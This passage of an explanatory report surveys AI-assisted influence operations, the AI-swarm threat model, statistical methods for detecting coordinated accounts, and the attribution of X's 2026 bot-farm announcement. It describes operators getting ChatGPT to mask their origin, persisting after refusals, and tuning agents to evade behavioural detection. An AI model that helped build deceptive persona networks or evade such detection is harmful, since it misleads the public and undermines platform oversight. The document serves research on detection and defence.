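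OpenAI has published more cases, and the campaigns usually showed little sign of an audience. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that requested large batches of short comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. They requested text in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which means it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts.

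In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators told the model to remove any clues that they were Russian. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Posts on social media typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, which covers campaigns that run on several platforms and show some sign of reaching real audiences.

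In that campaign, language models supplied only the promotional posts, replies and some channel logos, while the copied articles made the institute look authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise found that AI-generated content did not seem to be decisive in how much engagement posts got. The popularity of the accounts that published them mattered more.

Operators can also use language models for work that never appears in a post. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. An investigator who looked only for machine-written text would miss this use.

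Language models sometimes refuse to help with influence operations. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic found that its models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time in simulated influence operations. An operator who keeps trying may therefore still get help, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several companies' models for different parts of their work.

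The companies' reports probably underrepresent skilled operators. A company sees only its own users and reports only those it catches, and an operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers leaves the company no prompts to examine. The small audiences in these reports are good evidence that using a language model doesn't guarantee reach, but larger campaigns may have gone undetected.

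In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy. The researchers said that GoLaxy had gathered data on members of the US Congress and developed an AI system for tailoring propaganda to individuals. GoLaxy denied having created a bot network. Such documents can show what a company intended or offered to clients, but they are weak evidence of how many people its propaganda reached.

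### The warning about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of a more capable kind of network. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

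Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about manufactured consensus, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could make an opinion look popular in many communities at once. It could also test many versions of a message, see which ones users prefer and recommender systems promote, and spread the most successful ones faster than a human team could. The researchers add that swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdrew from public life, and that fear of bots could lead people to dismiss real users as fake.

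They present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. The commercial operator that Anthropic described came close to meeting parts of the definition of a swarm. It ran persistent personas on two platforms and used a model to choose their actions. Swarms are therefore hard to dismiss as technically unrealistic, but their effects are more doubtful.

One reason for doubt is that a swarm still needs people's attention. Its agents can like and reply to one another's posts, but it is uncertain how much this would raise the posts' ranking. Another reason is that simpler methods may be enough for operators. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the first months of the war in 2023, and identified 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts. The groups relied mostly on retweets and copied text, and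 the accounts they promoted generally got little engagement from outsiders.

That study provides only limited evidence against swarms. The tweets date from 2023, before AI agents became as capable as they are now. The method flags accounts that share unusually similar words, links, images or retweets, so it is better at detecting copied text than a swarm designed to avoid repetition.

Schroeder and colleagues could also answer that a swarm can work through thousands of small conversations over several months, without any single post reaching a large audience. This makes the theory harder to test with view counts, and there is no evidence from the disclosed campaigns that such conversations changed a community's opinions. The swarm paper's warning about what operators can build is credible, but the claim that swarms would shift public opinion remains a prediction.

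### Signals that survive human-looking text

A language model can hide who wrote a post more easily than it can hide everything an account does. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) tested this on 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts Reddit had linked to the IRA. They recorded the order in which each user started threads, commented, replied or waited, and trained classifiers on these patterns without using the text.

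The best behavioural classifier had a macro-F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one that used text. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a classifier identifies the Russian accounts and ordinary users. With only three actions from each account, the best behavioural classifier scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%. The Russian accounts tended to start several threads in quick succession, whereas new users more often began by replying to other people. The Russian accounts were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute (25.2% of the time, against 12.8%) and more likely to go silent for over three days.

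These patterns may not carry over to accounts run by language models. The data come from 2015 to 2018, and the 99 accounts belonged to one organisation whose employees probably followed similar instructions. Even among them, 18 behaved more like ordinary users than the rest did. An operator could tell an AI agent to reply more often and wait longer between posts. Randomly changing 10% of the recorded actions lowered the simplest behavioural classifier's score by only one point, but an agent that deliberately imitates ordinary users is a harder test than random changes.

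Accounts that serve the same client eventually have to promote the same people, stories or websites. This shared goal is harder to disguise than an account's habits, so researchers increasingly look for joint behaviour instead of judging one account at a time. The fox8 bots had human-looking profiles and varied text, but they all linked to one or more of the same three websites. The sites' domains were registered within two days of each other in February 2023, and all three led to the same server address.

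## Finding coordinated accounts

Accounts that look ordinary individually can look suspicious as a group. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, give the example of usernames. When a Twitter account changed its username, another account could take the old one. One account changing its name is normal, but a group of accounts passing the same names around is unlikely to be a coincidence.

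In March 2017, 23 accounts used the name @GullyMN49 within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier for an offensive tweet about President Obama. The operators may have been trying to keep the persona active despite complaints to Twitter. Another six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be trying to raise money from both supporters and opponents of Trump.

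Pacheco and colleagues compared bot scores for coordinated and other accounts in three datasets. The coordinated accounts were more likely to have high scores, but in two of the datasets most of them had scores typical of humans. A search for accounts with improbably similar behaviour had found them despite those scores. The search relies on the assumption that strangers act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. It also needs no labelled training examples, which helps when an operator tries a new tactic.

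### The standard method, step by step

Researchers first choose a trace, an action that can be compared across accounts, such as sharing a link, hashtag or image, reposting a tweet, or posting at a particular time. The choice depends on what they suspect. For example, if a network seems to be promoting a website, they would compare links.

They then build a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and fill in how often each account shared each link. They leave out accounts with little activity because two people who had each shared only one link, and happened to share the same one, would otherwise look identical.

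Sharing a popular link is weak evidence of coordination, so researchers give popular links less weight. A common formula weights each link by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 10 shared gets a weight of ln(1,000), or 6.9, and one that 5,000 shared gets ln(2), or 0.69.

The usual measure of how alike two accounts are is cosine similarity:

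similarity = sum of (A's entry × B's entry) for every link ÷ (length of A's row × length of B's row)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine similarity of two rows is 0 if the accounts have no links in common and 1 if they shared the same links in the same proportions.

Suppose two accounts each shared four links once, and three of the links are the same. The result depends heavily on which links are popular:

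| Case | Weights of the three common links | Weight of each account's other link | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links equally rare | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Two common links are viral | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 ÷ 2.02 = 0.50 |
| Only the other links are viral | 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 3 ÷ 3.01 = 0.997 |

In all three cases, the accounts have three of their four links in common. In the second, most of those three links were ones that everybody was sharing. In the third, the accounts shared the same unusual links and differed only in which viral link they shared.

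Researchers then keep only the ties between the most similar accounts. When Pacheco and colleagues studied retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, they kept the strongest 0.5% of ties among 11,669 accounts. As with bot scores, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more coordinated accounts.

The remaining ties group the accounts into clusters. In the simplest method, two accounts belong to the same cluster if any chain of ties connects them, so one mistaken tie can merge two unrelated groups. In the White Helmets data, one cluster retweeted messages supporting the organisation and another retweeted messages against it.

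The last step is to read what the accounts posted. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster of accounts posting identical sequences of hashtags had 404 members. All of them used an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The method had correctly found coordinated posts, but coordination alone doesn't show that a group is deceptive.

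### Links shared within seconds

Fabio Giglietto and colleagues applied a similar idea to Facebook. According to Schneider and colleagues, their method looks for accounts that repeatedly post the same links within a short time of one another, and they used it to study the 2018 and 2019 elections in Italy. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes their reasoning that, although many accounts may share the same link, "it is unlikely, unless a consistent coordination exists" that they do so repeatedly within the time limit.

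A rough calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose two pages each post a news story at a random moment in the six hours after it appears. The chance that they post it within 10 seconds of each other is about 1 in 1,080. If they both post the same 20 stories, the chance that this happens at least twice is about 1 in 6,200.

Among 1,000 pages, there are 499,500 possible pairs. If every pair had 20 stories in common, about 80 pairs would pass the test by chance. Requiring four near-simultaneous posts instead of two would reduce the expected number of false alarms to nearly zero.

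If two accounts repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other, that is good evidence that something connects them, but the connection may only be a common source. For example, two local newspapers could do this all day if both automatically post every story from the same news agency.

### How close in time is close enough

To find coordinated accounts, researchers have used time windows ranging from one second to a week. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much the choice matters by comparing seven window lengths, from 10 seconds to a day, on data from 14 known influence operations. They linked accounts that reposted the same content in the same window.

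For an operation linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, more than 80% of short time windows contained a cluster made up mostly of the operation's accounts. For operations linked to Armenia and Venezuela, short windows almost never contained such a cluster, because the accounts acted more slowly or went quiet for long periods. Longer windows captured more of the slower activity but also included ordinary users who had reposted the same content.

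Panayiotou and colleagues found that precision, the share of a cluster's members who belonged to the operation, was often very high in short windows. But they calculated it only from windows in which at least one cluster consisted mostly of the operation's accounts, so it does not show how often a cluster found in new data would be part of an operation.

The team also tried overlapping windows. If one account reposts a message at 11:59:58 and another at 12:00:02, windows that start on the hour would separate them, while overlapping windows could put both in the same window. The overlap made almost no difference, possibly because the team had already merged each pair of neighbouring windows before looking for clusters.

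Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a sharp cut-off. In their method, evidence fades gradually as the gap between two actions grows. Each time two accounts use the same item, such as a hashtag, the strength of their tie increases by:

e^(−β × time gap) ÷ (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

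β sets how fast the numerator shrinks as the time between two posts grows. If β is 0.1 per minute and two accounts use a hashtag five minutes apart, the numerator is 0.61. The tie between them then grows by 0.061 if 11 accounts used the hashtag, but by only 0.0006 if 1,001 did. If the two posts were an hour apart, the hashtag used by 11 accounts would add only 0.00025.

### Combining several traces

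Operators can coordinate through hashtags in one campaign and reposts in the next, so a method that uses only one of these traces can miss them. In tests by Iannucci and colleagues, counting the retweets that accounts had in common failed to detect the Iranian campaigns. Their method keeps a separate network for each trace, with its own value of β, and looks for clusters across all the networks.

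They compared 20 methods, including several versions of their own, on 26 influence operations. The combined method had the best average rank, 3.12, on a measure of precision they designed to reward large, accurate clusters. A method that looked for synchronised mentions of other users was close behind at 3.38. Across all six measures, the mention-based method had a better average rank than the combined method, 4.74 compared with 5.10.

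The combined method's main advantage is that investigators do not have to guess which trace an operation will leave. Its main weakness is that it tends to split an operation into several clusters. Most accounts in the clusters belonged to the operation, but even the best cluster often contained only a small part of it.

In their study of tweets about the Israel-Hamas war, Elmas and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.001% of ties for each of five traces, then merged the results. The groups they analysed contained only ties based on retweets or similar wording, and no pair of accounts was connected by both. Using more traces therefore helped them find different groups but didn't strengthen the evidence about any particular pair.

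The 11 detected groups had very different purposes. One mainly amplified accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader, while another copied a Quaker lobbying organisation's message calling for a ceasefire. The team examined 191 widely retweeted posts and found 12 misleading ones, all from three of the groups, so it would have been wrong to treat most of the groups as disinformation campaigns.

### Posting apps as a trace

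Twitter's data once included the name of the app that posted each tweet, such as Twitter's own iPhone app or a tool that controls many accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses these names to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021.

Some apps had names chosen to look official, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". In one group, 12 accounts linked to the IRA used five apps, and activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts retweeted real news organisations alongside fake local ones such as @TodayPittsburgh. The shared accounts and matching schedules are strong evidence that one operator controlled the apps.

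A shared app is weaker evidence of coordination by itself. The IRA and a Venezuelan campaign both used Twibble.io, a commercial service that automatically turned news feeds into tweets, although the campaigns were otherwise separate. Pote and colleagues also found 48 apps named "erased" plus a number, used in 12 campaigns. They suggest that the apps belonged to a service for hire. Twitter may instead have given these names to deleted apps, which would explain the shared prefix but not why the same numbered app appeared in several campaigns.

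Ordinary users' accounts can also behave as if they belonged to a network. Pote and colleagues connected a new test account to a game from the RoundYearFun family of apps. The app then used the account to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the researchers. Many people playing such games could show suspiciously similar activity without knowing it.

The team tested whether app data helped distinguish operation accounts from comparison accounts in the 26 operations Iannucci and colleagues had used. They ranked accounts by the most traces linking each one to any single other account. In the median operation, a randomly chosen operation account ranked above a randomly chosen comparison account 56% of the time without app data and 64% with it, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

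The improvement was consistent except for Cuba, but 64% is far too low to identify individual accounts reliably. X has also stopped providing the app information, so researchers cannot apply the method to new tweets.

### What could happen without coordination

All of these methods need a way to decide how much similarity is surprising. Keeping the strongest 0.5% of ties does not provide one, because every dataset has a strongest 0.5%, even if nobody in it is coordinating.

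A null model describes what the data would look like without coordination. Pote and colleagues built one by shuffling the links between accounts and apps 1,000 times, keeping the number of apps per account and accounts per app the same. They kept a tie between two accounts only if their real similarity was unusually high compared with the shuffled versions. Two accounts that both use a very popular app would often match in the shuffled data too, so that match is weak evidence of coordination.

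Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show how much the detection of coordinated accounts depends on the null model. For each item that a pair of accounts had both used, the researchers measured the average time between one account's action and the other's next action. They then generated 100 random versions of the timing. If none had an average gap as short as the real one, the p-value was 1 in 101. Finally, they combined each pair's p-values across items.

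They tried four ways of generating the random timing on the 26 operations. For each operation and trace, they calculated whether a reasonably fast method should be able to detect the group:

| What the null model preserves | Cases in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| Only the period in which accounts used that kind of trace | 84% |
| Each account's own active period | 81% |
| Each account's active dates and usual hours | 54% |
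| The times at which accounts in general used the item | 36% |

Two football fans who always post as soon as a match ends would look suspiciously synchronised under the first three null models, but not under the fourth, which accounts for the thousands of other people posting at the same moment.

But the fourth model can also miss real coordination. If only two accounts in a dataset shared a link, the record of when everyone shared it contains only their two posts. The random versions can then never have a longer gap than the real one, so the pair cannot look unusual. None of the four models accounts for both the item's popularity and people's daily habits.

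### When a group is too small to find

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* also gives formulas for how large or synchronised a group must be to be detectable. The score for a pair of accounts is −ln(p) − 1, where p is the pair's p-value, and it averages 0 for accounts that act independently. A coordinated group's signal is the average score of all its pairs. A signal of 1 corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.14, and a signal of 5.3 to about 0.002.

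For a population of 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these approximate limits:

| Accounts in the group | Signal below which reliable detection is impossible | Signal above which fast methods work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Analysts can detect a group of 500 accounts even if each pair is barely more synchronised than chance, because the group contains nearly 125,000 pairs. A group of 20 has only 190 pairs, so detecting it requires a signal about 90 times as strong. Between the two limits, searching every possible group might succeed but would take far too long.

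"Impossible" here means that the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real group add up to at least 34%, whatever test someone uses. The formulas assume that every pair of accounts in the group is equally synchronised and that pairs are independent of one another. Real operations have subgroups with different tasks, so the limits are a rough guide.

In theory, combining several kinds of trace makes smaller groups detectable. With four equally informative traces, the signal needed for detection falls by half (1 ÷ √4). The benefit was smaller in the 26 operations, because the typical pair of accounts shared only one or two kinds of trace, and different accounts left different kinds. Combining all the traces often made it harder to recover an operation's members.

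The most important result for investigators is that a dense group of accounts is not enough to show coordination. Under the second null model, theory predicted that detection would be impossible in ten cases. A search found a statistically significant dense group in each of the ten, but only one of those groups matched the operation better than a random selection would have. Many dense groups consisted mostly of comparison accounts.

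This result is also a reason for caution about the 2025 method, which chooses the β that produces the clearest communities. Clear communities can appear even in random networks. Including ordinary accounts can change the conclusion. When Valeria Pantè and colleagues included them in 2025, they found no statistical evidence for the coordination between different states' operations that earlier studies had suggested.

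### Testing on operations that platforms caught

To test a detection method, researchers need to know which accounts belonged to an operation. They mostly rely on takedown datasets, which contain posts and account records that a platform releases after removing an operation. One collection covers 26 operations from Twitter's releases. Ozgur Can Seckin and colleagues added comparison accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. Many recent papers use this collection, so their results do not confirm one another as strongly as results from separate datasets would.

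Takedown datasets contain only the accounts the platform caught. Suppose an operation has 100 accounts and the platform finds the 60 most obvious ones. If a detection method finds the same 60, testing it against the dataset would suggest that it caught the whole operation, although it missed 40 accounts.

A better method might flag 80 of the 100, including 32 that the platform missed. If those 32 are among the comparison accounts, they would count as false alarms, and the method's measured precision would be 60% (48 ÷ 80) even though every flag was right. Methods would therefore score higher if they made the same mistakes as the platform.

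The results of *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* show signs of this problem. The simplest null models, which ignore people's daily habits, recovered the operations best. If operators had been imitating normal routines, those models should have done worse. The accounts may have made no effort to hide their timing, or Twitter may have missed the ones that did. The sampling of comparison accounts could also explain this result, since the collection includes at most 100 posts from each of them on the relevant dates.

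The paper's method reached a median F1 score of 0.62 for accounts that reposted the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the operation's accounts that a method finds. But the researchers gave their method the number of operation accounts to find, which an investigator would not know. The earlier methods had a different advantage, because their scores came from whichever cluster best matched the operation. The result is encouraging, but both advantages skew the comparison somewhat.

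The share of operation accounts also varies widely between datasets. In the version of the data that Pote and colleagues used, one Russian operation had 20 accounts alongside 25,550 comparison accounts. The Egypt and UAE operation had 224 alongside 242, so even a random selection would have a precision of about 48%. This may partly explain why that operation looked easy to detect in the tests of time windows. Real platforms are much more like the Russian case, where even a small error rate among ordinary users would cause false flags to outnumber correct ones.

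The labels may be incomplete or wrong. Reddit named 944 accounts it had linked to the IRA, but 797 had no visible activity when researchers collected the data. Schneider and colleagues could use only 99. Their behavioural classifier consistently treated three of the 99 as ordinary users, and the posts from these three contained no clear sign of propaganda. Reddit may have mislabelled them, or had private evidence such as IP addresses.

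Simulations can test tactics that are missing from takedown datasets. Schneider and colleagues simulated an operator taking over ordinary users' accounts. When only the first 10% of an account's history came from its original owner, the behavioural classifier scored 90.1% and a text classifier scored 88.1%. When half of the history came from the owner, the scores were 86.1% and 86.6%, and the behavioural results varied more. Buying or stealing old accounts could therefore remove much of the advantage of studying behaviour.

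### Estimating how far coordinated accounts spread posts

Finding a coordinated group does not show whether it helped a message spread. Di Marco and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates this for a cascade, the branching path a post takes as people repost it from one another. The algorithm counts the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. It then calculates the highest count that the same number of accounts could have reached from any positions in the cascade.

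If five coordinated accounts passed a post to six ordinary users, and five accounts in the best positions would have passed it to 60, the coordinated accounts had 10% of the maximum influence. In larger cascades from the 2019 UK election, the figure was often around 10%. Among the 4,116 cascades analysed, high percentages appeared mainly in small ones with few coordinated accounts.

A score of 10% is better than it sounds, because the maximum assumes that someone knows in advance exactly who will repost from whom, which no operator does. The cascades are also partly guesswork. Twitter's data did not record whose retweet a person had seen, so the researchers assumed that people retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed. A similarity method had flagged the UK accounts, but there was no evidence that they were fake.

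The researchers also simulated how messages would spread from accounts in Twitter's takedown datasets, giving each newly reached user a 30% chance of passing a message to each connected user. The accounts in most of the Iranian operations, and in those linked to Ecuador and Cuba, spread messages further than the same number of accounts at the centre of the retweet network. Operations linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did less well by this measure.

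These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, not how many people they reached. The networks contain only the removed accounts and a sample of comparison accounts. The 30% is an assumption, although other values gave similar results. The contrast with the UK could mean that state-backed operators are better at finding useful positions, or that the UK detection method flagged people who were not running a campaign.

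### Extending the methods to video

Nearly all of this work uses text, links and retweets from Twitter. Pacheco and colleagues argued that their method could work on any platform with suitable data. The steps would be much the same for TikTok or YouTube, where researchers could compare soundtracks, spoken words, captions, images from the videos, or posting times.

It is hard to decide when two videos are the same. An operator can crop a clip, change its colours, add a new voice or put it next to unrelated footage, so two videos might carry the same message without sharing an identical frame. Pote and colleagues cite work by Luca Luceri and others that found political accounts on TikTok using AI-generated voices and split-screen videos to amplify their messages.

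Even still images are hard to match. In their study of the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues compared the distribution of colours in each image, a method that caught copies with small changes in brightness or cropping. They found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. Elmas and colleagues used a neural network to compare images. When they set the threshold so that 98% of matches were correct, the system found only 48% of the copied or slightly altered images.

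Many honest users also make similar videos on purpose. TikTok encourages people to reuse popular sounds and imitate one another's clips, so a shared soundtrack is weak evidence of coordination unless few others have used it. If the recommender system shows the same video to thousands of people with similar interests, many of them may respond to it within minutes without any contact. A null model for TikTok would need to account for what the system had recommended to each user, which outside researchers usually cannot see.

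## Deception and attribution of account networks

Coordinated accounts deceive readers if what readers believe about the accounts is false. Meta tests for coordinated inauthentic behaviour by looking for fake accounts, and several common kinds of campaign are borderline cases under this test.

### Hard cases of inauthenticity

Suppose 5,000 fans of a singer agree to post the same hashtag at eight in the evening. A method that detects coordinated posting would flag them, but they deceive nobody. Although most use pseudonyms, each account belongs to one fan who wants the song to trend, as readers assume. If 500 fans ran ten accounts each, the posts could look identical, but readers would think the crowd was ten times its real size. The platform might tell the two cases apart from login and device data, but outside researchers usually could not.

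Activists often post from a shared script, like the accounts that copied a Quaker organisation's call for a ceasefire. Copying a message one agrees with is much like signing a petition, and a reader who thinks each person wrote the words is only slightly mistaken. Whether account holders consented to the activity matters more than whether they wrote the words. Backfire Trump and the game that Pote and colleagues tested could produce activity that looks equally coordinated, but Backfire Trump's users had presumably chosen to let the app tweet for them, whereas the game used the researchers' account to like posts without telling them.

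Party volunteers are harder to judge. Suppose a party sends its members talking points every morning, and 300 of them post them from their own accounts. The people are real, and their opinions probably are too, but readers can't see that the party asked for the posts. That hardly matters if the members' profiles name their party, because people expect supporters to repeat the party line. It matters more if members pose as undecided voters or if the party pays them. Meta's definition probably wouldn't cover even those cases, because real people run all the accounts.

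Influence operations can also pay real people to make content. In September 2024, US prosecutors indicted two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, for secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that the press identified as Tenet Media. The company paid well-known American commentators for videos, which it published on YouTube, TikTok, X and Instagram. The commentators appeared under their own names, and several said they had not known where the money came from. According to the indictment, the operation invented an investor to explain the funding.

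If the accusation is true, the scheme was an influence operation, because the sponsor hid its role and so misled viewers about who was paying. It would not count as coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Meta's sense, because no fake account was central to it. The payments do not show that RT changed the commentators' opinions, since it may have paid for more videos from people who already held views it liked.

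An operator can also use fake supporters to encourage a genuine speaker. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States. They asked ChatGPT for messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer, now in the United States, to criticise American policy in videos, though any criticism he made would have been authentic.

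Meta's narrow definition is practical because a company can often establish that an account is fake without judging whether its owner is sincere. But an operator with enough money can avoid the rule by hiring real people.

### Attribution as a chain of claims

Attribution is the judgement of who runs, pays for or directs an operation. A phrase such as "Chinese bots" or "Russian trolls" can combine five separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

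| Claim | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts are linked | Shared devices and logins, matching posts, common websites | Platforms hold the technical records, and outsiders can see posts | Strangers can share an app, an office connection or a news source |
| They are run from a particular place | IP addresses, language, working hours | Platforms, and partly outsiders | Operators can hide their location or work another country's hours |
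| A particular organisation runs them | Domain registrations, leaked documents, former employees | Registrars, journalists, investigators | Registrants can give false names, and firms can subcontract |
| The organisation works for a client | Contracts, invoices, bank transfers | Banks, courts, the firm and its client | Payments can pass through intermediaries |
| A state directs the work | Orders, internal messages, testimony | Intelligence agencies, prosecutors | A state can approve of a campaign, or even fund it, without directing it |

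Confidence usually falls as the claims become more ambitious. If investigators were 90% sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones were true, they would be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵). A platform can therefore be nearly certain that accounts are linked and still have little idea whether a government is involved. Investigators don't always establish the claims in the same order, however. A genuine contract can identify a client before anyone knows where the staff work.

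Login and device records are often the best evidence that accounts are linked, and only the platform can see them. Renée DiResta analysed account networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that worked with platforms' takedown datasets. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), she writes that technical records could give Twitter confidence that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the government directed it. Outside researchers, however, could follow the same operation across several platforms.

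Working hours are weaker evidence of where operators are based. Activity between 01:00 and 09:00 Greenwich time matches office hours in Beijing, but also in Taipei, Singapore, Manila and Perth. Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency worked shifts to match American time zones, so anyone inferring their location from their hours alone would have placed them in the wrong country.

Domain registrations can link websites to one another more easily than to an owner. For example, the registration records of the three fox8 sites are good evidence that the sites share an operator, but do not identify that operator.

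Payments are direct evidence of who the client is, but tracing them may require the power to demand bank records. Prosecutors in the Tenet Media case described transfers through foreign shell companies, which researchers could not have found by reading posts. Leaked documents can also reveal clients and intentions, but they may be forged or selectively released, and a firm's sales material may exaggerate what it did.

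OpenAI's data-centre case shows how an investigator can grade these claims separately. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write posts in which supposedly ordinary Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. It judged that the accounts "likely originated in China". The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. People outside China also do both, so these facts alone would be weak evidence.

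The operators also asked ChatGPT to edit their own work reports. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. One report is unusually direct evidence of an intention to deceive, because it described how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that the platform would not detect coordination.

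OpenAI was more cautious about state direction, writing that the activity "appears consistent with" a commercial ecosystem that supports the Party-state's priorities. Users of the same accounts requested insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, which makes a government client more plausible. But a firm with government clients might choose some subjects itself, for instance to make its personas look American, so having such a client wouldn't prove that the government ordered the posts about data centres.

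### X's announcement about Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate". The posts argued that data centres strained the electricity grid and raised household bills, and some included cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

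X published the totals, a description of the messages and some screenshots. It did not name the accounts or their operators, give evidence of a connection to China, or release engagement figures. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X also did not explain what the other 199,000 or more accounts were doing. The article's headline says the bots posted "to thousands of followers", but X had released nothing to support this.

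It was unclear whether X had acted against the accounts. TechRadar reported that X had suspended accounts, while Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, wrote that it was uncertain what action X would take. X's statement that its policy is to suspend accounts that break its authenticity rules could be read either way.

Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, checked part of the announcement by searching a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts. None had received any engagement, and he said each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

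The same hashtag appears in OpenAI's June report, which also describes cartoons about the grid operator's capacity auctions. X was therefore probably describing, at least in part, a campaign OpenAI had already disclosed. Anyone can use a hashtag, so the match is not conclusive, but the obscure subject and similar cartoons make a coincidence unlikely.

Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that "No real humans saw these posts". This slightly overstates the case, because people can see a post without reacting to it, and he identified only 59 of about 200 accounts. But X has published no evidence that the other accounts drew more attention, while its own announcement received 3.2 million views.

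### How people used the announcement

Opponents of data centres had faced accusations of foreign influence before X commented. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* describes letters that Senator Tom Cotton and Republican leaders of a House committee sent in June 2026 asking federal officials to look into foreign campaigns. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda.

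According to Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, responded to X's figures by saying, "The negative sentiment started with China", and told people not to "succumb to the PsyOp". IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reports that in September a witness from the Bitcoin Policy Institute cited both of X's totals to a House subcommittee while arguing that China was turning Americans against AI.

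X released nothing that supports Maguire's claim about where the opposition began. Walker cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. That increase came after the January posts that Linvill found. A Chinese operator may well have tried to exploit the issue, but electricity bills and local building plans also gave people reasons to object.

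The subcommittee witness also alleged that a businessman in Shanghai supported American nonprofits that campaigned against the technology industry. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to investigate such groups. The alleged arrangement is closer to the Tenet Media case than to a bot farm because the campaigners are real people. Testing the allegation requires evidence about who funded them, whether they disclosed the funding and whether the money came with instructions.

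In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) reviewed the evidence shortly before X's announcement. He thought most of it consisted of ineffective bot farms, critical coverage in Chinese state media and a billionaire's support for fringe groups, although he accepted that these groups had helped block data centres in one or two places. A successful local campaign could be evidence that the groups had influence, but not that the bots did.

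X also had a commercial interest in the subject, because Musk's AI businesses depend on data centres. This gives outsiders good reason to want the underlying records, though it doesn't make the announcement false.

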